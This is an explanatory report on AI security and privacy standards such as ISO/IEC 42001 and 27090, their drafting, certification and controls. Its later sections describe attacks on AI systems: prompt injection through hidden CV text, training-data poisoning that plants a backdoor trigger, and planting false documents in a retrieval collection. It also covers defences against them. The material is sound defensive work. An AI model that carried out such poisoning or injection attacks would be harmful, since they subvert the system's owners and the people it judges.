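# Security and privacy standards for AI systems and how they fit existing requirements

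## What AI security and privacy standards are

AI security and privacy standards are published documents in which expert committees set out how an organisation should protect its AI systems from attack and protect the people whose data those systems use. Most build on older information security and privacy standards that many companies already follow. A bank that adds a chatbot therefore already has many rules in place, and has to find out which of them still work for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

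Much of a standard consists of controls. A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, such as encryption or a rule that two people must approve a release.

### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. They do most of their security and privacy work in JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. About 100 countries were collaborating in it around 2022, when Koerner and Rannenberg surveyed the field in *Standardization landscape for privacy*.

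Within JTC 1, subcommittee SC 42 covers AI, and SC 27 covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy. ISO created SC 42 in 2017, with ANSI as its secretariat, and it had 45 published standards according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. SC 27 is much larger, with 210 published standards and another 82 in development by Koerner and Rannenberg's count. SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, while SC 27 produced the texts on attacks against AI systems (ISO/IEC 27090) and on personal data in them (ISO/IEC 27091).

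In Europe, CEN and CENELEC run joint committees, including JTC 21 for AI and JTC 13 for cybersecurity and data protection. JTC 21 writes the standards that the European Commission requested to support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, which began as a telecommunications body, wrote EN 304 223 on the security of AI models and systems. According to an ISO glossary, a European standard (EN) is mandatory for CEN's members. These members are national standards bodies, which must adopt the text, but companies do not have to follow it. The international committee SC 27 also worked with JTC 13 to prepare the July 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the security family.

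The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency, and national standards bodies do not vote on its documents. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 at the direction of Congress (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025, *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*). The framework is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

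### From committee draft to publication

An ISO/IEC text's label changes as it advances and indicates how much the wording may still change. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rulebook, sets out the process (ISO/IEC, 2026). A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least four or five of those countries must also send experts. A working group then writes a first text, which goes to the national bodies as a committee draft (CD) for at least eight weeks of comment. Drafting continues in rounds until the chair judges that there is consensus, meaning that no important interest maintains sustained opposition on a substantial issue. Consensus does not require unanimity.

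The next stage is the draft international standard (DIS), which all national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A DIS that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee usually issues a final draft (FDIS) for a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Once the FDIS has passed, nobody may change its technical content.

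ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to complete this process. SC 27 began work in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, and comments on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*. The later dates come from the catalogue of Serbia's national standards body, ISS: the DIS vote closed on 10 July 2025 (ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*), the FDIS was registered on 12 March 2026 (ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*), and the standard was published on 14 October 2026 (ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026)). The committee draft's scope covered "security threats and failures", but the published scope replaces "failures" with "compromises", so someone who relied on the 2024 text would expect a somewhat wider standard than the one published.

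ISO/IEC 27091, the privacy counterpart to ISO/IEC 27090, was registered as a final draft on 13 July 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*. The Directives allow twelve weeks to send out the ballot, six for the vote and six for publication. Counted from registration, that would run to late December 2026. ISO/IEC 27090 took seven months to complete the same steps. At that pace, ISO/IEC 27091 would be published in February 2027.

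Most of these texts cost money, even as drafts. ISO offered the Draft International Standard of ISO/IEC 27091 for 67 Swiss francs. Public accounts of the standards therefore often rely on free previews, catalogue abstracts and commentaries. Accounts based on a draft may not match the final text.

### Requirements, guidance and reports

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021) assigns a verb to each kind of statement. "Shall" marks a requirement, which is an objectively checkable criterion that an organisation has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law.

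Requirements must be verifiable, which is harder to achieve for AI than for most products. Drafters may not use vague phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they may not specify a product's stability or reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. "The model shall be adequately resistant to data poisoning" would be too vague to allow. It would also be hard to fix, because data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves, and no test covers every way of doing that. The verifiability rule probably helps explain why so much of the new AI material either prescribes a process, such as assessing a risk and recording the decision, or only gives advice.

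Published documents fall into three main kinds. The first is management-system standards, which include ISO/IEC 27001 (security), ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy) and ISO/IEC 42001 (AI). An outside certification body can audit an organisation against each requirement in one of these standards and certify how it manages security, privacy or AI. The certificate does not prove that a particular model is secure. Koerner and Rannenberg put the total number of standards at more than 24,000 and found that certification or accreditation was available for only a few.

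Guidance standards, such as ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 27091, contain recommendations, and nobody can be certified against them. A standard's title does not always show that it is guidance. The title of ISO/IEC 27090 included "Guidance" in the final draft but not in the published edition, yet ISO's abstract, as reproduced by ISO27001security, still describes the contents as guidance.

Technical reports only provide information and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. One example is ISO/IEC TR 42103, an overview of synthetic data in AI systems, which BSI listed as in drafting in 2026. A fourth type, the technical specification, can contain requirements. ISO uses it for subjects still under development, partly to collect feedback before a full standard.

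A single family of standards can include several kinds of document. The preview of ISO/IEC 27000 (ISO/IEC, 2026) sorts the security documents by function: ISO/IEC 27001 is the specification, ISO/IEC 27002 supplies candidate controls, ISO/IEC 27003 to 27005 help organisations meet the specification, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 deals with conformity assessment.

### What makes a standard binding

Part 2 of the Directives states that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that legislation or a contract can. The word "shall" in a standard means only that an organisation which skips the required step cannot claim conformity.

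Law can give a standard force indirectly. The European Commission may request a standard to support a law and cite the result in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. As iTeh Standards' *Privacy information management system per EN ISO/IEC 27701* (2026) explains, products that follow it then have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can still prove compliance in other ways, but this usually takes more work.

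Buyers can impose standards more directly through contracts and procurement. A customer can require ISO/IEC 27001 certification in a supply agreement, and a public buyer can make it a condition of a tender. A standard's non-binding advice can also carry some weight. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warned in the German newsletter KANBrief that judges and contract partners might expect a company to have known and followed even this content where relevant to the case.

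### The requirements an organisation already has

A company that adopts AI usually has five sets of requirements in force.

- An information security management system (ISMS) comprises the policies, roles and processes by which the company governs information security, as specified in ISO/IEC 27001.
- A privacy information management system (PIMS) does the same for personal data, meaning information that can be linked to a living person. Its standard, ISO/IEC 27701, has a new edition dated 14 October 2025 in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 27701:2025* (2025). A company can now certify a PIMS without first having an ISMS, as the certification firm DNV points out in DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*.
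- Life-cycle and software requirements fix what a system has to do and how engineers test, release and retire it.
- Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people rights over their data.
- Customer contracts add promises about security, audits and the deletion of data.

A single deletion request shows how AI strains existing requirements. Suppose a customer asks a retailer to erase their record. The retailer deletes the row and a test query comes back empty, which appears to satisfy the deletion procedure, the software test and the contract clause. But the retailer had already trained a model on that table. The model has no row to delete because its parameters are a mixture of everything in the training data, as Oualha (2025) explains in *SoK*. Language models can also memorise passages of their training data word for word. An outsider could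 also try membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a person's record was in its training data.

Retraining without the record would solve the problem, but for a large language model that can take months. Oualha describes a faster method called SISA. Engineers split the training data into separate shards, train one sub-model on each, and combine the sub-models' answers, for example by majority vote. To remove a record, they retrain only the sub-model trained on it. With 20 equal shards, this takes roughly a twentieth of the work of full retraining, or less if they can restart from a version saved before the record was used. Approximate methods take even less work but may leave some of the record's influence behind.

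SISA helps a retailer only if it built its model that way from the start, so a deletion rule that used to concern the running database now concerns how training is designed. The commentary in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, written when the standard was a Draft International Standard (DIS), listed the withdrawal of consent after training among the issues the draft did not adequately address.

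### The AI life cycle

The standards need a common description of an AI system's life cycle to specify when a requirement applies. ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI concepts and terminology, divides the life cycle into inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. It also provides for continuous validation and re-evaluation, because a model's performance can decline when the data it receives in use drifts away from its training data. ISO/IEC 5338 describes the processes carried out in these stages. It takes most of them from established systems and software engineering standards and adds some for AI, such as data engineering. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 draws on both documents.

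Oualha divides the life cycle more coarsely into data preprocessing, model building and model serving, which helps show where attacks occur. Poisoned data usually enters before or during training, while membership inference targets the finished model. The retailer's deletion request also arrives during operation, but meeting it means returning to the data and the training. This is harder when two organisations share the life cycle. The developer builds or adapts the AI system and the deployer uses it under its own authority, so a deployer may receive a request that only the developer can carry out.

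### Privacy-enhancing technologies

A privacy-enhancing technology (PET) is a technique that lets people use data while limiting what anyone learns about the individuals in it. Oualha groups PETs by whether they remove private information, hide it or withhold it. The main families are these:

- Anonymisation and pseudonymisation delete identifying details or replace them with stand-ins, though someone may still re-identify people by linking the result to another dataset.
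- Aggregation and generalisation make records coarser, so that individuals stand out less.
- Synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones that have similar statistical patterns.
- Machine unlearning removes or reduces the influence of chosen records on a trained model.
- Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise, so that a result reveals little about whether any one person's record was included.
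- Federated learning trains a shared model where the data already sits and passes on model updates in place of the records.
- Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation allow calculations on data that the party doing the calculating cannot read.
- Confidential computing processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot look into.

SC 27 has been standardising some privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs); Koerner and Rannenberg mention its work on homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation. PETs can interfere with security. A team that cannot see the training data will find it harder to spot poisoned records, and a sealed environment may produce less detailed logs than an auditor wants.

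### The main documents

In July 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) issued a second edition of ISO/IEC 29151, which covers controls for personal data. A draft European standard refining ISO/IEC 27701 went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 17926*.

| Document | Subject | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI across an organisation | Certifiable requirements | Published 2023 |
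| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security management | Certifiable requirements | Current edition 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Privacy information management | Certifiable requirements | Current edition October 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | Guidance | Published October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Privacy in AI systems | Guidance | Final draft, registered July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 29151 | Protection of personal data | Controls, requirements and guidance | Second edition July 2026 |
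| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and life-cycle stages | Terminology | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | AI life-cycle processes | Process standard | Published 2023 |
| EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | Baseline requirements | Published |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft in support of the EU AI Act | Draft |
| prEN 17926 | European refinements to ISO/IEC 27701 | Draft basis for certification | At enquiry since May 2026 |
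| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risk | Voluntary framework | Published January 2023 |

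## ISO/IEC 42001: managing AI across an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems, rather than to individual models.

The free preview, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), reproduces the requirements as far as impact assessment in Clause 6. Davies's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* summarises the later clauses and the controls for privacy professionals.

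An organisation that wants a certificate has to meet every requirement in Clauses 4 to 10, but it can leave out controls in Annex A if it gives a reason.

A retail chain that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might buy an AI system to rank job applicants by their CVs. The chain would be a deployer of that system.

### Scope, roles and policy

Under Clause 4, the chain first has to work out what could affect its management of AI, such as employment law, regulators' guidance and its contract with the vendor, and whether climate change is a relevant issue. It then has to identify the interested parties, including applicants and store managers, and decide which of their requirements the management system will address.

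The chain must also determine its role for each AI system. The roles listed in the preview include providers, producers, customers, partners and the people a system affects. The labels can mislead because the list counts "AI deployers" as producers, along with developers and testers, and "AI users" as customers. A company that only uses a system it bought would probably be a customer in this list, although EU law would call it a deployer. The role can determine which requirements and controls apply and to what extent. If the chain tuned the model on its own past hiring decisions, it would take on some of a producer's work and would struggle to justify leaving out the controls on training data.

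Next, the chain writes down the scope of the management system. The scope might include recruitment but leave out the model that forecasts demand in the chain's warehouses. If the scope covers only part of a company, "organization" and "top management" in the standard mean only that part and the people who run it. The certificate likewise covers only what is in scope.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for providing resources, building the standard's requirements into ordinary business processes and issuing an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting AI objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also assign responsibility for conformity with the standard and for reporting on performance. Clause 5 leaves the chain to decide whether the ranking system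 may reject an applicant before a person has read the CV.

### Risk to the company and impact on applicants

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Before assessing any risks, the chain has to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The risk assessment in Clause 6.1.2 then has three parts:

- Identify the risks that could help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives.
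- Analyse each risk by its potential consequences for the organisation, for individuals and for societies, and by its realistic likelihood where that applies.
- Compare the results with the criteria and decide which risks to treat first.

The assessment process must produce consistent and comparable results when people repeat it, regardless of who takes part.

Clause 6.1.4 adds an AI system impact assessment, which covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessors must consider the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. They document the result, and the organisation must consider it in the risk assessment.

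Suppose 20,000 people apply to the chain each year for 500 jobs. The system wrongly marks down 600 good applicants because they have gaps in their employment history, and many of them are parents who stayed at home with young children. The chain still fills all 500 jobs with capable people. It misses a few better hires and faces a small risk of a discrimination claim, as long as the applicants do not know why they were rejected. Someone who considered only the company's interests would therefore score the risk from this error as low. But 600 applicants lose a fair chance at a job, and most of the harm falls on those parents.

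The risk assessment should cover some of this, because Clause 6.1.2 also includes consequences for individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42001 notes that an organisation can use the impact assessment for that step. But the risk assessment is meant to identify what affects the organisation's AI objectives. If the chain's only objective is to halve the time it takes to hire someone, effects on the 600 applicants do not hinder it, and the assessors may never list them as risks. The impact assessment does not depend on the objectives.

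It therefore makes sense to do the impact assessment early, even though it comes later in the text. According to the preview, the order of the requirements does not imply an order of implementation.

Two guidance standards help with this work. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies general risk management to AI, and notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to it for managing risk and deciding how much to accept. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, covers impact assessment, including when in a system's life to assess it and what to record. It was published more than a year after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certified organisations designed their impact assessments without the finished guidance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists both guidance standards among those related to ISO/IEC 42001.

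Davies expects an AI impact assessment to look much like a data protection impact assessment and suggests combining the two. This would save the chain some work, since it probably has a template for assessing how it handles applicants' data. But it would have to widen the template, because a data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, while Clause 6.1.4 also covers effects on groups and societies. If the chain is the largest employer in a town, a systematic error against parents could affect the local labour market even if the chain handled every CV lawfully and securely.

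### Choosing controls and justifying the choice

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, or deciding what to do about the risks. The chain first chooses its treatment options and determines which controls they need. It then compares these controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any, and looks for risks that need controls not listed there. It also has to consider the implementation guidance in Annex B. Finally, it writes a treatment plan, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

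Organisations use Annex A as a checklist after doing their own analysis. A company may meet the requirement with only 30 of the 38 controls if it has good reasons for its selection, but it does not meet the requirement by adopting all 38 without assessing its risks.

The organisation lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability, where it also justifies what it includes and leaves out. Acceptable reasons for leaving out a control include a risk assessment that shows no need for it and the absence of any external requirement for it. Under a note to the definition, the statement has to reflect the identified risks as well as the controls.

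The chain's statement might include event logs, because without them nobody could reconstruct why an applicant ranked low. It might exclude the control on data preparation because the vendor trains the model, but that reason would no longer hold if the chain sent the vendor its own hiring records.

The chain would also need a control against prompt injection, which Annex A does not list by name. Prompt injection uses instructions placed in a model's input to divert it from its intended use, as when an applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations design additional controls or take them from existing sources, so the chain could write its own filter for hidden text or look for a control in a more technical standard.

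### The 38 controls

Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups, a count that also appears in Dialectica's *The Market for AI Governance and ISO 42001 Adoption*. Davies summarises the groups. The table paraphrases the individual controls in plain words.

| Group | What the controls cover | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | AI policy; alignment with other policies; review of the AI policy | 3 |
| A.3 Internal organisation | Roles and responsibilities; reporting of concerns | 2 |
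| A.4 Resources | Record of resources; data; tools; computing systems; people and skills | 5 |
| A.5 Impact assessment | Assessment process; documentation; effects on individuals and groups; effects on society | 4 |
| A.6 Life cycle | Development objectives; development processes; system requirements; design records; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; technical documentation; event logs | 9 |
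| A.7 Data | Data for development; acquisition; quality; provenance; preparation | 5 |
| A.8 Information for others | Information for users; external reporting of adverse effects; communication of incidents; reporting obligations | 4 |
| A.9 Use | Processes for responsible use; objectives for responsible use; keeping to the intended use | 3 |
| A.10 Third parties | Division of responsibilities; suppliers; customers | 3 |

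Four of these matter most to a security or privacy team.

Alignment with other policies means checking where AI affects the organisation's existing rules. The chain may promise in its privacy policy to delete unsuccessful applications after six months. If the vendor keeps the CVs longer than that to improve its model, the chain is breaking its promise and has to address the conflict in both its AI policy and its privacy policy.

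Data provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. For security, the record helps engineers trace poisoned training data to its source and find other data from the same place. For privacy, it can show whether a particular person's data went into a model, which the organisations involved need to know when that person asks for erasure.

Event logs let investigators reconstruct what a system did. They also create a new store of personal data, because a log used to explain an applicant's ranking is likely to contain details about the applicant. The chain has to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them. Its existing security and privacy rules will cover part of that decision.

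The supplier control is probably the most important for this chain, because the chain cannot inspect the vendor's model. Davies describes the aim as making sure that suppliers' AI fits the organisation's own approach. The chain would need contract terms that oblige the vendor to announce model updates, share test results and help with deletion requests. Without such terms, the chain might be unable to carry out its own AI policy.

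### Running and checking the system

Clauses 7 to 10 cover the routine work. Davies's summary of Clause 7 includes resources, communication, staff awareness of the AI policy, and evidence that people are competent for their jobs. Under Clause 8, the chain carries out the assessments and treatments it planned under Clause 6 and documents the results. A new version of the vendor's model would be an obvious reason to reassess the system.

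Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and periodic management reviews. Davies points out that organisations can choose what they monitor and measure. The chain has a chance of noticing the 600 people whom the system marked down if it tracks how often parents and other applicants reach the shortlist. Tracking only the system's uptime and the average time to hire would produce good-looking reports while the error continues.

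Clause 10 covers failures to meet a requirement, which the standard calls nonconformities. An internal auditor might find that store managers copy the system's ranking without opening the CVs, although the chain's procedures require them to read each one. Reviewing the affected applications would fix the immediate problem, but a corrective action has to remove the cause, for example by hiding the ranking until the manager has read the CV.

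### Building on an existing ISO/IEC 27001 system

ISO/IEC 42001 uses the harmonised structure of ISO management standards, with identical clause numbers and titles and much shared text. An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore extend its existing audit programme, management reviews, document control and corrective action procedure to AI.

The two systems share more structure than content. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, examined the gap using IT-Grundschutz, a detailed security framework compatible with ISO/IEC 27001. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes it as modules, each covering a subject such as backups or cloud services. Pötsch identified common uses of AI, described the infrastructure behind them and tried to model that infrastructure with the existing modules. Where no module fitted, Pötsch proposed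 a new one, drawing on a framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and on other AI security guidance.

Many existing modules carried over, including those on data protection, backups, cloud use, outsourcing and general software. Pötsch proposed four new ones, for AI governance, data, models and the platforms that run AI services. The study also separates the security side of each subject from what an AI management system should add. For training data, the security system protects against unauthorised access, loss and manipulation, and the AI management system covers quality, timeliness, provenance and relevance.

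For the retail chain, the division might look like this:

| Area | What ISO/IEC 27001 already provides | What ISO/IEC 42001 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Management routine | Internal audits, reviews, document control, corrective action | AI within the scope of each |
| Risk assessment | A method for risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information | AI objectives, and consequences for individuals and societies |
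| Impact assessment | No direct equivalent | A documented assessment of effects on people |
| Data | Access control, backups, protection from tampering | Quality, provenance and suitability for the model |
| Models | General software and change controls | Validation, monitoring of behaviour, transparency |
| Suppliers | Security terms for cloud and outsourcing contracts | Division of responsibility for the AI system |

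The ranking system shows why the additions matter. It could mark down every applicant with a career gap, and the security team would have no incident to report because all the applicants' data would remain confidential, intact and available.

Pötsch's study does not establish its claim that an organisation with a security management system can add an AI management system with "minimal effort". It compares documents, gives no count of the AI uses it considered, and does not follow any organisation through the work or measure hours or costs. It gives better evidence of which subjects the existing modules miss. Pötsch also finds that the ISO standards do not clearly define the boundary between the two systems, so each organisation has to set it. The chain should at least avoid having two teams keep separate lists of the same suppliers and risks.

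Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, gained certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 after one combined audit, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). The auditors raised no nonconformities. This shows that a combined audit is feasible for a firm that builds AI systems, but the article does not cover how much effort the firm saved.

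### How certification works

ISO leaves certification to outside bodies, and accreditation bodies check that these are competent. For example, ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands have all accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. Davies advises organisations to check that their certification body has registered with the national accreditation body. An unaccredited company can also sell certificates, but no accreditation body will have checked its auditors.

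All certification bodies for management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is meant to support their competence, consistency and reliability, and accreditation bodies can use it as a criterion. The added requirements are needed because auditors who know how to check a firewall policy may not know what a reasonable test of a ranking model looks like. Certification bodies issued the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was final.

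A certificate normally lasts three years. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors review the documents and the organisation's readiness. In the second, they check whether people follow the system in practice. They return for smaller surveillance audits in the following years, and a full recertification audit must happen before the certificate expires. ISO's 2022 edition of its annual certificate survey reflected this cycle by counting a certificate as valid only if a certification body had issued it that year or in the previous two.

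AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer using a different AWS service would have to check whether the certificate now covers it.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has less legal effect in Europe than some marketing implies. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard unchanged in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, but adoption did not make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

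### How many organisations have a certificate, and does it help?

The number of certified organisations is uncertain but appears small. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put it at fewer than 500 worldwide in early 2026 without giving a source. A low number suited the company's argument that certifying early is an advantage. GlobalSTD (2025) reports 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for 2024. If ISMS.online's estimate is roughly right, there was about one organisation with an AI certificate for every 200 security certificates.

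The ISO Survey for 2025 included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The survey counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025 and is a better source for precise figures than a vendor's estimate. It counted more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for quality management under ISO 9001.

There is much less evidence on whether certification works. No published study seems to measure whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces incidents, improves models or protects the people affected. The closest evidence is *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for applications built on large language models. It covers 122 studies, selected from 4,512 records found in five databases for January 2022 to March 2026, and 12 regulatory and standards documents. It found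 that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them, and that the field had no shared metrics for accountability. The review compares the literature with ISO/IEC 42001 but does not test what happens when a company adopts the standard.

A good study of certification's effects would be hard to design. Companies choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already manage AI better than their competitors, so a simple comparison of the two groups could overstate the effect. Incident counts could understate it, because a company that adopts the reporting controls may record problems that it used to miss. Researchers would need to follow similar companies from before certification and measure something that does not depend on the companies' own reporting, such as their systems' error rates in independent tests.

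### What a certificate proves

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a certificate confirms an organisation's processes, not the safety of any particular AI system. Davies also complains that the standard gives little detail and sets neither prescriptive requirements nor principles for using AI. The drafters intended much of this. According to the introduction in ISO/IEC's preview, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" so that organisations can combine it with other standards and their own experience.

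This freedom makes the certificate less informative to anyone who relies on it, because an organisation sets its own risk criteria, chooses its own measurements and can justify leaving controls out. Two retail chains using the same ranking system could both be certified even if one accepts that it wrongly marks down 1% of good applicants and the other accepts 10%. An auditor might challenge the second chain's reasoning, but the requirements set no maximum error rate.

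An audit with no findings, such as those at AWS and Dynascale, means that the auditors found no unmet requirement in what they examined, but it does not show that the models made no harmful mistakes. Even a control that is in place may not work, and the standard's definition of a control includes a note to that effect. AWS describes its audit as giving customers assurance about its *commitment* to responsible AI, which is a fair description of what a management-system certificate can support.

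Defenders of the process approach can reply that a test of a system soon goes out of date. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a system that passes inspection one day may behave dangerously the next, after a model update or a change to the documents it draws on. A test report from March is weak evidence about the version that the chain is using in September. A working management system would require someone to notice the update, assess it and act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims less for certification. If an AI system takes actions of its own, the risk assessment in Clause 6.1.2 means that a certified organisation must at least have written that down.

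This is a good argument for having a management system as well as tests, but a poor one for accepting a certificate in place of tests. The process catches a dangerous update only if the organisation monitors the right things, and the standard lets the organisation choose what to monitor. A chain that measures only uptime and hiring speed could keep its certificate for three years without discovering that its system gives parents lower scores.

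A buyer can learn more by asking for the documents behind a supplier's certificate. The scope shows whether the certificate covers the product, and the Statement of Applicability shows which controls the supplier left out and why. The impact assessment and recent test results for the product are even more informative. The supplier has considerable discretion over sharing these documents, since the standard requires it to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate" and lets it decide who sees an impact assessment. The buyer should therefore write access into the contract. If the system reads documents from strangers, as the ranking system does, the buyer should also ask which attacks the supplier has tested it against, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify which attacks to test for.

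## ISO/IEC 27090: attacks on AI systems and their mitigation

ISO/IEC 27090 describes attacks on AI systems and advises organisations on how to detect them and limit the damage. The retail chain that ranks job applicants with AI already has to assess that system's risks under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27090 gives the chain's security team a list of attacks to look for.

ISO27001security outlines the published edition. Clause 5 covers how information security applies to AI, and Clause 6 covers the types of compromise. Clause 7 covers the mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with each other. Annex A maps attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets they target. Annex B describes AI versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning.

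The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each explaining how it works, what it can lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. The attacks include data and model poisoning, evasion, model theft, membership inference, prompt injection, and output injection, in which a model's output carries an attack into another program.

### The link with the OWASP AI Exchange

The standard gives each attack a page, which leaves little room for technical detail. It makes up for some of this with more than 100 references, according to IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, offers more depth in its AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI threats and controls. A group of more than 170 authors keeps the guide up to date.

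Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange, also belongs to the working group for ISO/IEC 27090, according to the Exchange's *Connect with us*. He told OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025) that the project had contributed its security framework to the standard by February 2025. The Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* says the contribution was 70 pages long and claims that its introduction to AI security is completely aligned with the standard.

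All of this evidence comes from the contributors. The April 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) had only 46 pages, so the committee probably shortened or dropped much of what it received. The two lists of attacks match closely, though. The Exchange is therefore a good source on how the attacks work but a weaker one on what ISO recommends against them.

### Where ordinary security still applies

According to ISO's abstract for the standard, established cybersecurity practices remain essential. An AI system runs on ordinary servers and networks, so someone who steals an administrator's password can copy the training data. The OWASP AI Exchange treats AI security as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme. The programme continues to protect the organisation's other assets and adds those specific to AI, such as the training data, the model, and the model's inputs and outputs.

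The first step for the retail chain, which already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, is an inventory. The accompanying catalogue of controls, ISO/IEC 27002, covers access rights, logging and suppliers, but these controls will protect a model only if the chain has listed it as an asset and made someone responsible for it. OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* recommends that the security programme cover the whole AI life cycle. That would include training and testing environments that the chain's security team may never have reviewed.

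Attacks that need no break-in are harder to handle. The chain wants applicants to upload CVs, and a company that sells access to a model wants customers to send it queries, so access control lets in any attackers among them.

### Poisoning

Suppose the chain retrains the ranking model on its past hiring decisions. Someone who can edit those records adds 200 invented applicants who mention the same obscure training course and received top marks, and the model learns to favour applicants who mention it. Its accuracy in the usual tests hardly changes, because no CV in the test set mentions the course. The attacker can then apply with a CV that mentions it. Security researchers call a hidden trigger like this a backdoor.

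To poison the data, an attacker needs access to it, which they can get by breaking into a database, working at the company or supplying a dataset. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for example by tampering with it before a customer downloads it. Either way, the model no longer behaves as its owner intended.

Many AI systems search a collection of documents for each question and insert the relevant passages into the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who plants a false document in the collection can change the system's answers immediately, without altering the model's training.

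Detection depends heavily on records, such as the provenance records that ISO/IEC 42001 covers. For document collections, OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* advises logging every addition, change and deletion with its source, the account responsible, the time and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content). The team should also turn on the storage system's log, because a change that bypasses the normal import process won't appear in the import log.

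Access control, separation of duties and supplier checks make poisoning harder. Engineers can also alter the training data to weaken the poison. With images, slight JPEG compression can destroy a pattern of fine noise before the model learns it. A visible patch survives slight compression, so engineers have to use stronger changes and vary them at random, or the model may still learn the pattern. Limiting how often people can query the model does little against a backdoor, because the attacker already knows the trigger and may need only one query.

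Familiar security controls are weakest when poisoned examples arrive through an approved source. For example, a supplier may have collected its data from public websites that anyone can edit. An organization using the data can demand provenance records from the supplier, but strict access rights on its own servers will not keep the poisoned examples out.

### Evasion

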